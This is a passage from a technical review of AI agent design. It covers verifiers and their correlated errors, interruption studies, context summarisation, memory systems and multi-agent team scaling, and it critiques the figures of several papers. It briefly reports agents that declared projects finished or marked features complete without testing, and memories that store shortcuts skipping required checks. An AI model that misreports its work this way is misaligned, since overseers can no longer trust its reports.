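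More recent studies also mostly find that different models make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on estimating quantities and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors. The correlation did not clearly differ between models in the same family and models in different families.

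These studies mostly used questions answered without tools. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) is closer to agents' work because it tested systems from six labs on questions that required searching for evidence. The correlation between one system being right and another being right averaged 0.43, based on only 41 questions.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Under the formula that discounts related test episodes, they were worth about 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges, and the panel was no more accurate than its best member. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, and the reference answers were majority votes of 100 people, but differences in how much those people disagreed explained only a small part of the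 panel's shortfall on the main dataset.

A similar calculation works for one agent and one verifier. Suppose each misjudges 20% of cases. If their errors were independent, the verifier would miss 20% of the agent's errors. If the errors have correlation ρ, it misses

0.2 + 0.8ρ

With ρ at 0.39, a verifier that is right 80% of the time overall can miss 51% of the agent's errors.

A checker written as ordinary code is largely unaffected by how the agent describes a case. A rule that reads the fare field and blocks changes to basic economy tickets gives the same answer even if the agent has misdescribed the ticket. But someone has to translate the policy into that rule, and if a model does it, any misunderstanding of the policy can end up in the code. Code is also poorly suited to judging whether a customer's "fine, I suppose" counts as consent.

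Formal checks might help a lot with tasks that have explicit constraints, such as travel planning. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews early results on the TravelPlanner benchmark. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan for 0.6% of trips, and later reasoning models reached about 10%. The best combination of reasoning models with formal verifiers and critics reached about 65%. The systems also differed in other ways, so the verifiers may not account for all of the improvement.

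### When blocking an action helps

Even a verifier that catches most errors can make an agent less successful, because the agent may not repair what the verifier catches, and the verifier will also block some correct actions. Let:

- v be the share of proposed actions that are wrong
- r the share of those that the verifier catches
- q the share of caught errors that the agent then repairs
- f the share of correct actions that the verifier blocks
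- u the chance that such a block ruins the step

Without a verifier, a step succeeds with probability 1 − v. With one, it succeeds with probability

1 − v + vrq − (1 − v)fu

The verifier therefore raises step success only if vrq exceeds (1 − v)fu. The table uses illustrative values of r = 0.8, q = 0.2, f = 0.05 and u = 0.3, although q is close to the 19% of erroneous steps from which Qwen3-8B recovered in *ReflectPO*.

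| | v = 0.10 | v = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from repairs, vrq | 0.0160 | 0.0032 |
| Loss from wrongly blocked actions, (1 − v)fu | 0.0135 | 0.0147 |
| Net change in step success | +0.0025 | −0.0115 |
| Wrong actions that run without the verifier | 10% | 2% |
| Wrong actions that run with it | 2% | 0.4% |

The same verifier slightly helps the weaker agent and harms the stronger one, because the stronger agent makes fewer errors to catch and proposes more correct actions that the verifier might block. The benefit and harm balance when about 8.6% of proposed actions are wrong. If the agent repaired 80% of caught errors instead of 20%, they would balance at 2.3%, so explaining an error clearly can matter as much as catching it. A code-based check that never blocks a correct action can't lower success in this calculation.

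But both agents execute 80% fewer wrong actions, assuming that they never execute a caught error, even after a failed revision, and that false alarms don't cause new mistakes. Over 20 independent steps, the stronger agent's chance of completing the task falls from 67% to 53%, while its chance of taking at least one wrong action falls from 33% to about 8%. An airline might accept that trade-off for refunds but not for baggage questions.

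### Accurate warnings can still do harm

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested a similar calculation on whole runs. If a share p of runs fail without help, and interruptions rescue a share c of those but ruin a share d of the runs that would have succeeded, the success rate changes by

pc − (1 − p)d

In one study, researchers trained a small model to predict during a run whether the agent would fail. On unseen tasks, it gave a step from a failing run a higher risk score than a step from a successful run about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

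On the question-answering benchmark HotPotQA, interruptions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38% or less in nearly every version, while GLM-4.7 lost zero to four points. On ALFWorld, where Qwen3-8B failed most tasks without interruptions, the best version raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. A pilot on ALFWorld had estimated that 89% of runs would fail without interruption, and that interrupting would rescue 12% of those runs but derail 56% of the runs that would have succeeded, for an expected gain of about 4.5 points.

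The predictor learned from the outcomes of whole runs, so a high score didn't mean that the latest action was wrong. The standard warning didn't identify any mistake either. Qwen3-8B solved 57% of HotPotQA questions without interruptions, 51% when the predictor interrupted it, and 49% when the researchers interrupted it at random equally often. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from the interruption itself. More specific explanations raised Qwen3-8B's success from 50% to 54% but cut MiniMax's from 37% to 25%.

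They also calculated how much perfect judgement could improve results on HotPotQA. Interrupting only the runs that would otherwise fail would add 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the model. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would add 6.7 to 11.0. The second option needs two full runs, though, and works only for tasks the agent can safely attempt twice.

### Reviewing each tool call

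A reviewer that explains what is wrong with a specific call should help more than a general warning. *Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026) paired a GPT-4o agent with a separate GPT-4o reviewer that checked its responses, including tool calls before they ran. The reviewer raised the average success rate on τ²-bench from 48.7% to 55.8%. The whole gain came from telecom support, where success rose from 41.2% to 64.0%. Success fell slightly in airline support (42.0% to 40.7%) and retail support (62.9% to 62.6%).

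The reviewer's performance depended heavily on its instructions. On single tool calls, the reviewer sometimes rejected a correct call because the response contained no result, although the call hadn't run yet. An explicit instruction reduced the share of cases with needless extra rounds from 23% to 8%. On τ²-bench, however, the researchers' benchmark-specific prompt did worse than their generic one.

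They also report that a stronger reviewer, o3-mini, corrected 36.8% of GPT-4o's errors on single tool calls and made 11.7% of its correct responses wrong. They present this as a benefit three times as large as the risk. But GPT-4o was already right about 91% of the time, so at those rates the reviewer would fix about three responses in every 100 and make about 11 wrong. Yet their reported accuracy rose by about one point, so the rates and the accuracy figures can't both be right as described.

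### Separate control over actions and completion

DeReAct's two gates cover all three points in the loop. The Critic checks proposed commands, and the Context Manager checks established facts and completion. Vohra and colleagues tested the design with Qwen3-Coder-480B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 as the acting model, on 165 GAIA questions and 489 SWE-bench Verified issues, with three attempts at each. The table shows average success rates as percentages.

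| Benchmark and acting model | ReAct | Critic only | Context Manager only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, Qwen3 | 34.9 | 35.6 | 39.8 | 41.4 |
| GAIA, Sonnet | 50.3 | 51.5 | 54.7 | 54.5 |
| GAIA, Opus | 61.6 | 59.4 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3 | 37.0 | 43.6 | 33.5 | 44.0 |
| SWE-bench, Sonnet | 48.9 | 51.3 | 52.2 | 54.1 |
| SWE-bench, Opus | 65.9 | 66.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

The full design added 6.5 to 7.0 points for Qwen3, the weakest model, and 4.2 to 5.2 for Sonnet, although Sonnet's gain on GAIA could be due to chance. It made almost no difference to Opus. This matches the arithmetic, because a better agent leaves fewer errors to catch.

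On GAIA, nearly all the gain came from the Context Manager, but on SWE-bench, the Critic alone gave Qwen3 most of its gain. The Critic checked only security and syntax on SWE-bench, and when used alone it rejected a third of Qwen3's commands. An ordinary parser could do much of the syntax checking without a model. The Critic's setup also probably caused some unnecessary blocks. Its SWE-bench prompt advised it to approve a command when its confidence was below 0.7, but the software blocked any command approved with confidence below 0.7.

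Frequent vetoes didn't guarantee better results. With only the Context Manager, Qwen3 lost 3.5 points on SWE-bench, even though the Context Manager rejected 93% of the model's claims to be finished. Claude Opus 4.7 judged a sample of those runs and rated only 28% of the Context Manager's summaries as good and a third of its rulings on completion as poor. The acting model depended on those summaries because it otherwise saw only the first five steps and the 20 most recent. The Context Manager therefore changes the agent's memory as well as checking its work, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

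A weak Context Manager also lowered the strongest agent's scores. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 managed context for Opus on GAIA, with a window of 50 steps, it rejected 96% of final answers, and accuracy fell by five points. On SWE-bench, a version with a simpler prompt rejected only 10% of final answers, but success still fell by 4.7 points. The Opus results in the table used Opus itself as the Context Manager. They are the best of four configurations on GAIA and five on SWE-bench, chosen after trying them all on the same tasks, so they may be slightly too high.

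The two designs had unequal budgets. On GAIA, the average cost of a run rose from $0.02 to $3.67 with Qwen3, from $0.57 to $5.08 with Sonnet and from $1.70 to $4.85 with Opus. A limit of 1,000 steps let some failing runs continue for a very long time, which inflates these averages, but Qwen3's median cost also rose from $0.01 to $0.35. The differences were smaller on SWE-bench, where both designs cost $3.94 per run with Opus.

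At these prices, a stronger model was a better buy than adding the components to a weaker one. Opus alone answered 61.6% of GAIA questions for $1.70 each, while Qwen3 with both components answered 41.4% for $3.67. On SWE-bench, Opus alone cost less and succeeded more often than Sonnet with both components. The study didn't test a single agent with extra turns to check its own work, which would have been closer to Kang and colleagues' comparison of *PolicyGuard* with self-checking, so some of the gains may come from longer runs. Qwen3's gains may also come from Haiku's knowledge, because Haiku did all the checking and the researchers didn't test it as an agent by itself.

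The Context Manager seemed to improve how Opus reached its answers. On GAIA, the share of runs with complete evidence for the final answer rose from 61% to 70%, and the share in which the agent admitted guessing fell from 21% to 15%. Accuracy rose by only one point, partly because a correct guess earns full credit on GAIA. Opus 4.7 again judged the evidence, and because it is closely related to both the agent and the Context Manager, it may have missed some of the same mistakes they did.

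## Whether external memory and feedback loops help

The statement of facts that DeReAct rebuilds after each action is a form of memory, because the agent works from it instead of most of its transcript. External memory keeps the context short during a long run and lets an agent reuse what it learned on earlier tasks in later runs.

### Why long histories hurt

Models overlook facts in long texts. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with LongMemEval, a set of questions about past conversations that average 106,000 tokens. Qwen3.6-27B answered 68.4% correctly when it received the whole history and 84.6% when it received only the passages with the evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna, a stronger model tested on a fifth of the questions, had a smaller gap, scoring 84.0% with the whole history and 92.8% with only the evidence.

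Old mistakes also hurt performance while they remain in the context, as Sinha and colleagues showed by inserting mistakes deliberately. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study in which web agents succeeded 40% to 50% of the time on short tasks, but less than 10% of the time when the same tasks came inside a longer history. The agents failed mostly because they lost track of the goal or got stuck repeating steps. In another study, coding agents in long conversations re-read files and repeated tool calls that had already failed.

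The context window, the most text a model can take in at once, eventually fills up, mostly with tool results. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) reports that they make up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn in SWE-agent, a scaffold for coding agents. Some models also behave differently near the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early, which Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls context anxiety.

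### Summarising or dropping old steps

When the transcript passes a set length, a model can replace the older part with a summary. The agent continues from the summary and the latest steps, and the next summary condenses the previous one along with the newer steps. For the flight change, a summary might include that the customer wants Wednesday and that the fare allows changes. It could leave out the reservation number, or the fact that the customer has asked about the price but hasn't agreed to it. If the agent misread the fare, the summary could keep the mistake and drop the record that would have exposed it.

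A simpler method than summarizing uses ordinary code to hide old tool results while keeping the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Lindenbauer and colleagues compared both methods with keeping the full history on SWE-bench Verified, using five model configurations. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, the agent solved 53.4% of issues at $1.29 each with the full history, 54.8% at $0.61 with old results hidden, and 53.8% at $0.64 with summaries. Costs fell by roughly 40% to 57% in four of the five configurations.

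They conclude that neither method significantly lowers success, but one of their results contradicts this. With limited reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate fell from 40.4% to 36.4% with hidden results and to 31.4% with summaries, and both drops were significant. Summaries also made some runs longer. Without reasoning, Gemini averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with hidden results, possibly because summaries leave out signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to stop.

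In *ACON*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to write better instructions for the summariser. They ran an agent with and without summaries and picked out tasks that it failed only when its history was summarised. A model then compared the full and summarised histories, explained what the summary had lost and revised the instructions. A second round of revision cut material from the summaries that the agent hadn't used.

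In AppWorld, an agent operates simulated apps for things like payments and music. GPT-4.1 completed 56.0% of 168 AppWorld tasks with its full history, 43.5% with ordinary summaries and 56.5% with ACON's. ACON cut the average peak context from 9,930 to 7,330 tokens, but the agent took 23 steps instead of 16, and success on the hard tasks fell from 39.7% to 30.2%. With a small model writing the summaries, the estimated cost per task fell from $0.33 to $0.29. That estimate leaves out discounts for recently processed text, which favour a full history because its beginning never changes. In a separate timing test with a smaller agent, the median task took 88 seconds instead of 73.

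ACON's instructions did much worse with newer models. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, ran each of the same 168 tasks twice with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model and history | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3, full | 85.7 | 77.4 | 94.0 |
| MiniMax-M3, latest steps only | 63.7 | 53.0 | 74.4 |
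| MiniMax-M3, ACON | 62.2 | 47.0 | 77.4 |
| MiniMax-M3, TRACE | 77.1 | 67.3 | 86.9 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code, full | 82.7 | 73.8 | 91.7 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code, latest steps only | 58.3 | 47.0 | 69.6 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code, ACON | 42.9 | 31.0 | 54.8 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code, TRACE | 84.5 | 79.2 | 89.9 |

With ACON, MiniMax solved 30% of tasks in one of its two runs but not the other, compared with 17% with the full history, so summarising made the agent less consistent as well as less successful. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ACON, because its instructions were written for GPT-4.1, while Min and colleagues tuned their own method, TRACE, on MiniMax. But TRACE's instructions also worked on Kimi without further tuning, and ACON's didn't.

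An AppWorld agent seems to lose its place in the task when a summary replaces part of its history. Lost facts can't fully explain the damage, because the agent can look most things up again. Min and colleagues restored the apps to the same state at 590 points where a summary had been made, then let the agent continue with either the full history or the summary. With the summary, its first action was blocked or failed about 11 percentage points more often, and it then repeated more of its earlier calls. In another test, with a 2,000-token limit, they asked the agent for its next action at the point where it had originally ended the task. It stopped 67% of the time with the full history and 45% with the summary.

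*FlexA-Mem* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested a memory that includes a timeline on 147 AppWorld tasks, with predictions fixed in advance. With a 4,000-token budget, this memory beat the strongest rival memory by 12.2% and didn't differ significantly from the full history. At 6,000 tokens, the full system beat the timeline alone by 2.0%, which could be due to chance.

### Writing notes to files

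An agent can also save notes to a file, and these notes survive even if the scaffold clears all of the agent's context. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes this method. "Harness" is Anthropic's word for a scaffold. The report draws on engineers' experience with the company's own models and does not measure how much the notes help. It compares an agent on a long project to engineers who work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

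The first session therefore prepares the project for later ones. It creates a setup script, a progress log and a first saved version of the code, according to *TL;DR*, a developer's notes on the report. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, another outside summary, lists how Anthropic's agents failed. Some tried to build everything at once and ran out of context, leaving broken code with no explanation. In later sessions, agents saw the earlier progress and declared the whole project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them end to end.

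Notes can carry that last mistake into later sessions. If the agent logs that the login page works, it has little reason to check in the next session. A saved test result is safer than the agent's opinion, and so is a record kept by ordinary code, such as PolicyGuide's stored position in a workflow.

Anthropic has also compared summarising in place with a full reset, in which a fresh agent starts from a structured handoff note. Summarising alone didn't eliminate Sonnet 4.5's context anxiety, so Anthropic's engineers used resets. A reset removes the old errors and clutter, but the new agent has only the information in the note. Anthropic now cites these resets as an example of a design choice that can become outdated, and its *Agent Harness Design* (2026) also warns that assumptions about what a model can't do become outdated as models improve.

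### Retrieving past episodes

Episodic memory stores earlier conversations or tasks and brings back the ones that resemble the current task. Typically, software turns each description into a list of numbers, called a vector, and looks for the stored vector b with the highest cosine similarity to the new one, a:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Tasks with similar descriptions can need different solutions. For example, two requests to move a flight can look almost identical even if one ticket is basic economy, and an agent handling that ticket may retrieve an example in which the change was allowed.

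Many systems also rewrite what they store and lose details. In one example from He and colleagues, a user mentions that 500 points earn a $5 discount at a shop. The memory system recorded a "500 points discount offer" without the dollar amount, and the model later answered $1. Another system recorded the date a backpack arrived as the date its owner started using it.

Searching the original text is therefore hard to beat. On LongMemEval with Qwen3.6-27B, two rounds of ordinary search over the raw history scored 81.4%, while the best of 11 dedicated memory systems scored 79.4%. When He and colleagues also let one of the weaker systems search the raw history, its score rose from 73.6% to 82.8%. Rewriting helped with some questions, such as those that combine facts from several conversations. These tests measure recall, though, and an agent also has to act on what it remembers.

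### Storing procedures

*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) defines procedural memory as long-term memory for how to perform tasks. The skills that Anthropic's customers load into a single agent are one form of it. In *Memp*, Fang, Liang and colleagues (2025) built procedural memory from successful runs on training tasks. They stored each run in full, as a short general script, or as both, then gave the agent the closest matches before each new task.

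With both forms of memory, GPT-4o's success on unseen ALFWorld chores rose from 42.1% to 77.9%, and its average number of steps fell from 23.8 to 15.0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B gained about as much. The same memory had mixed effects on TravelPlanner. GPT-4o's plans scored higher on common sense (71.9% to 79.9%) but lower on hard constraints (12.9% to 9.8%). Claude's score on hard constraints also fell, while Qwen's rose. An agent may copy the structure of a plan that worked for one trip and miss what is different about the next one.

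Part of the benefit may come from seeing any worked example, whether or not it is relevant. On TravelPlanner, GPT-4o scored 71.9% for common sense without memory, 74.6% with randomly chosen memories and 73.4% with memories matched by the wording of the request. Matching by keywords did slightly better, at 76.0%. The relevance of the memories mattered more for Qwen. Retrieving too many memories lowered GPT-4o's results on ALFWorld, because the extra memories lengthened the context and were less likely to fit the task.

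He and colleagues later tested Memp and three other systems with the small model Qwen3.5-4B. They built each memory from training tasks and froze it before the test. For the simplest comparison, they put the complete records of the two most similar past tasks into the context. The table shows scores, with thousands of tokens per task in brackets. These token counts include each task's share of the tokens used to build the memory.

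| Memory | ALFWorld | WebShop | AppWorld | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 (76) | 45.9 (9) | 12.5 (278) | 61.0 (154) |
| Two raw past runs | 73.1 (235) | 38.4 (37) | 22.6 (340) | 69.0 (395) |
| Memp | 76.1 (238) | 44.5 (38) | 14.3 (317) | 62.0 (396) |
| ReasoningBank | 62.7 (254) | 34.3 (40) | 14.3 (384) | 51.0 (382) |
| G-Memory | 73.9 (260) | 39.5 (65) | 22.6 (389) | 78.0 (424) |
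| SkillPro | 47.0 (1,226) | 42.5 (298) | 10.7 (662) | 55.0 (1,334) |

Memp's large gain on ALFWorld held up, but the agent solved only four more of the 134 tasks with Memp than with raw records of past runs. Memp added little on AppWorld and τ²-bench, and every kind of memory lowered the score on WebShop, a simulated online shop. G-Memory, which combines general lessons with condensed past runs, did best on τ²-bench. Its 17-point gain is probably real, but with only 100 tasks, most of the other differences on that benchmark could be due to chance.

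On ALFWorld, Memp cut the average number of steps from 32 to 23 but tripled token use, because the agent re-read the retrieved examples at every step.

A bad procedure can also do more harm than a bad note, because the agent may apply it to many tasks. If an airline agent skips a required check and the booking still comes out right, the benchmark counts the task as a success, and the memory may store the shortcut as a procedure to follow. Procedures can also become outdated when the policy changes. Fang and colleagues found that revising a memory after it led to a failure worked better than only adding new ones, but the system needed a signal that the task had failed.

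### Outside feedback and self-comment

Some feedback gives the agent new information. A failed software test shows that the code gives the wrong result, a tool error shows that the reservation number doesn't exist, and a customer's reply may show that the agent picked the wrong booking. In the terms of Tran and Kiela's proof, these are new observations. A model's comment on its own work is only a message computed from context the model already had. The comment can still help if it draws attention to a neglected detail, but it can't reveal what is in a record the model hasn't read.

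*Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, a summary of Anthropic's engineering work, reports that models' bias towards their own work also limits how well they can critique it, especially in subjective areas such as design. Outside feedback has gaps too. For example, the airline tool does not flag forbidden changes.

Reflexion (2023), by Shinn and colleagues, combined the two kinds of feedback, using both the model's own critique and a signal that an attempt had failed. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a critique of what had gone wrong, and the scaffold added it to the context for the next attempt, as Albayaydh and colleagues describe. The model's weights didn't change. On HotPotQA, the failure signal came from comparing the answer with the reference answer. On programming tasks, it came from unit tests that the model had written, which could be wrong.

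A signal based on the reference answer helps even an agent that learns nothing between attempts, because the agent can stop once it succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, such an agent will solve the task within four attempts 76% of the time. To show that the critiques help, a study has to give the baseline the same number of attempts and the same signal. A company's agent usually has no reference answer, so it can't get that signal.

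### Better information or more attempts

When Memp and competing methods were tested with frozen memory, the agent got one attempt at each new task, so the gains came from examples of earlier tasks rather than from retries. Building a useful library of examples usually required knowing which earlier tasks had succeeded. Summaries add no information, but at best they let the agent use what it already has more easily and with less compute.

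It is less clear whether memory is the best use of the tokens. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-4B with Memp used about as many tokens as three attempts without memory would use, but He and colleagues didn't test three attempts. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) compared memory methods at an equal budget of six million tokens, including one version with more trials and one with verified outcomes. But the methods also stored and used their memories differently, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more trials from that of better feedback.

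## Which tasks gain from being divided among agents

Giving part of a job to another agent is another way to keep contexts short. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), mostly from Google and MIT, tested when this helps. They have since enlarged the study, and its latest version covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one design and one benchmark. The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and range from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

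### Four kinds of team

They compared a single agent with four arrangements:

- In an independent team, three agents work in parallel without communicating. The system joins their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralised team, three agents work under an orchestrator that also checks their results, over as many as five rounds.
- In a decentralised team, three agents have no leader. They exchange arguments over three rounds and settle on a shared answer.
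- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but the workers can also send each other a limited number of messages.

The table shows average success rates (%) across models, with the relative change from the single agent in brackets. The 80.8% improvement on finance is a rise of 28 percentage points, from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analysts' questions) | 34.9 | Centralised, 63.1 (+80.8%) | Independent, about 55 (+57%) |
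| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | Decentralised, 34.7 (+9.2%) | Independent, about 21 (−35%) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | Decentralised, 66.4 (+5.6%) | Independent, about 56 (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | Independent, 35.0 (+1.7%) | Centralised, 27.8 (−19.2%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2 | Hybrid, 51.1 (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4 (−14.9%) |
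| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8 | Hybrid, 34.6 (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0 (−70.0%) |

Across all the benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%. Only the finance and PlanCraft results are large and in the same direction for all four teams. The differences on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are much less certain. Each configuration ran on only 20 tasks there, so its 95% interval typically extends about 20 points either way.

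### Why finance gained and PlanCraft lost

In PlanCraft, an agent has to make an item from the materials it holds. In one run, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns. It looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team split the same job into three assignments. One agent researched the recipe, which takes a single lookup. Another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. The third did the crafting. Only the third assignment was needed, because the first two added messages but no useful information.

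On a finance question, the single agent searched for news of a merger, then searched company filings, and spent turns three to seven following up sources one at a time, but covered too little of the question. The centralised team gave regulation and news to one agent, filings to another and the effect on operations to a third, and the orchestrator combined their findings. None of the three needed to know what the others had found, whereas each step in making the wall depends on earlier ones.

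The orchestrator may account for less of the gain on finance than this comparison suggests. Independent teams, which had no coordination, achieved about 20 of the 28 points gained. The benchmark grades answers against an expert's rubric, so three reports joined together may cover more of the rubric than one. On BrowseComp-Plus, where each question has one correct answer, joining three outputs without choosing between them would help much less, and independent teams did badly there. A majority vote would have been a fairer test of independent work on such questions.

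Kim and colleagues also gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1. Finance, which had the largest gain from using multiple agents, scored 0.407, and PlanCraft, which had the largest loss, scored 0.419, so the score doesn't distinguish them. The researchers plausibly attribute the difference in results to how easily the work divides, but they didn't measure that before the runs. The complexity score is also calculated partly from how much performance fell when teams did the work, which is the result it would have to predict. The findings fit well with the hypothesis that separable work gains from being divided, but they don't show that a builder could classify a new task correctly in advance.

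### How equal the budgets were

The designs had the same tools and task prompts, but it is unclear whether they had the same budget. Kim and colleagues say in one place that they matched the maximum number of iterations, and in another that they matched reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. But their appendix limits a single agent to 10 iterations, while a decentralised team could use 27 (3 × 3 × 3) and a centralised team 45 (5 × 3 × 3), not counting the orchestrator's iterations.

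Their efficiency figures also suggest that the budgets were unequal. Centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall (46.3% against 46.6%) but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. The researchers put the teams' token budgets at 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's. Perhaps only the number of reasoning tokens was equal.

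This matters most for the finance result. A single agent that runs out of turns while reading sources one after another might do much better with 30 turns than with 10, but the study didn't test this. The losses on PlanCraft are more convincing, because the teams apparently had more computation available and still did far worse. Tran and Kiela, whose tests involved no tools, suggest that extra computation and poor use of context explain many of the gains that others have reported for teams.

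### Predicting which design will win

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation with 20 parameters to predict a configuration's success rate. Its inputs include the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's success rate, and measures of coordination such as how many messages the agents exchange. They tested the equation by fitting it to four fifths of the configurations and predicting the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every fifth.

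People still often quote results from the first version, which had 180 configurations on four benchmarks. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* on Google's blog, reported that the equation explained 51.3% of the variation (an R² of 0.513). With six benchmarks, the cross-validated figure is 37.3%, or 41.3% with a measure of ability based on the models' own results as single agents. An equation with only four parameters and no measures of coordination explains 36.0%. The other 16 parameters add about one percentage point, which is small compared with the variation between the five tests (a standard deviation of 17 points). One reason may be that each measure of coordination has a single value per design, applied to every benchmark, so it adds little information beyond which design the agent used.

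Kim and Liu also wrote that the equation picks the best design for 87% of the configurations left out of the fitting. They called these "unseen tasks", but the equation was fitted to other configurations on the same benchmarks. When the researchers tried it on BrowseComp-Plus with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, it picked the hybrid team each time. The hybrid team was never the best, and with GPT-5.2 it did worse than the single agent. For a new kind of task, a small comparison of designs is probably a better guide than the equation.

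The claim that teams do badly on tasks with many tools is weak too. Each benchmark has one fixed set of tools, so the study has only six tool counts to compare. The effect is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.205) when the analysis treats results from the same benchmark as related. Decentralised teams gained slightly on Workbench, which has 16 tools, while centralised teams lost 19% on Terminal-Bench, which has two.

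### When one agent is already good enough

The researchers' main conclusion is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. They call this capability saturation. As with verifiers, a better agent leaves fewer failures to fix, while the cost of coordinating stays. In the equation, leaving out smaller terms, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P

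P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%.

The cutoff is less exact than it looks because the 95% interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the 0.236 estimate were exactly right, teams could stop helping anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The 0.236 estimate also loses significance (p = 0.105) when the analysis allows for related results. The direct effect of the single agent's score remains significant in that analysis, but it mainly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are easy for other designs too. A related term also remains significant and offers indirect support for saturation, since it suggests that designs with more coordination trouble do worse where the single agent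 is strong.

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle. It reports that the rule was right in 94% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. By the published scores, the rule was right in 15 of 16 cases if a team counts as helping whenever the best of the four teams beats the single agent. That test is generous for the weaker agents, because even if all five designs were equally good, the best of four teams would beat the single agent about 80% of the time, ignoring ties. A single agent's low score on 20 tasks may also be bad luck, in which case a team can score higher without being better. If the single agent is compared with the average of the four teams, the rule was right in 13 of 16 cases.

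The rule holds up better for strong agents. In six of the seven cases in which the single agent scored at least 45%, no team beat it, even though the teams had four chances to win. So a builder whose agent already does well has some reason to leave it alone. But a 30% success rate isn't by itself a reason to add agents, because single agents made correct changes at about that rate on Terminal-Bench and the average team did worse.

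The rule also concerns the agent's success on a particular task, so newer models can still gain from teams. Gemini 3.0 Pro answered 36% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions alone and 50% as a decentralised team. GPT-5.2, which has the same general ability score, answered 45% alone and 48% with its best teams.

### The seventeen-fold error figure

The first version reported that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Kim and Liu described this as the rate at which one agent's mistake carries through to the final result. The 17.2 figure cannot mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Single agents failed on about 53% of tasks, so even a team that failed every time would fail only 1.9 times as often.

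The latest version separates two measures. The 17.2 comes from an analysis of the tokens in the agents' transcripts and estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures. The other measure is a team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which Kim and colleagues put at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Their overall average failure rates give 63.0% / 53.4% = 1.18 for independent teams and almost exactly 1 for centralised ones. Independent teams did fail more often, and an orchestrator may catch some mistakes, but the teams' failure rates were at most about 30% higher than the single agent's, not 17 times as high. The transcript measure also had no significant direct effect on success once the equation included the other coordination measures.

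### Forty-five agents looking for bugs

Searching software for security flaws ought to suit a team, because there is a lot of code to read and one agent missing a bug doesn't prevent the others from finding different ones. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with 45 agents and 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same prompt. The agents shared a forum where they could divide up the work and review each other's findings. A separate arbiter decided whether each reported bug was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that worked in parallel without communicating, each assigned to a particular section of code.

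With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 bugs while generating about 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 bugs while generating about 6.5 million tokens. That is roughly 100,000 tokens per bug for the coordinating agents and 310,000 for the separate agents, so the coordinating agents look three times as efficient.

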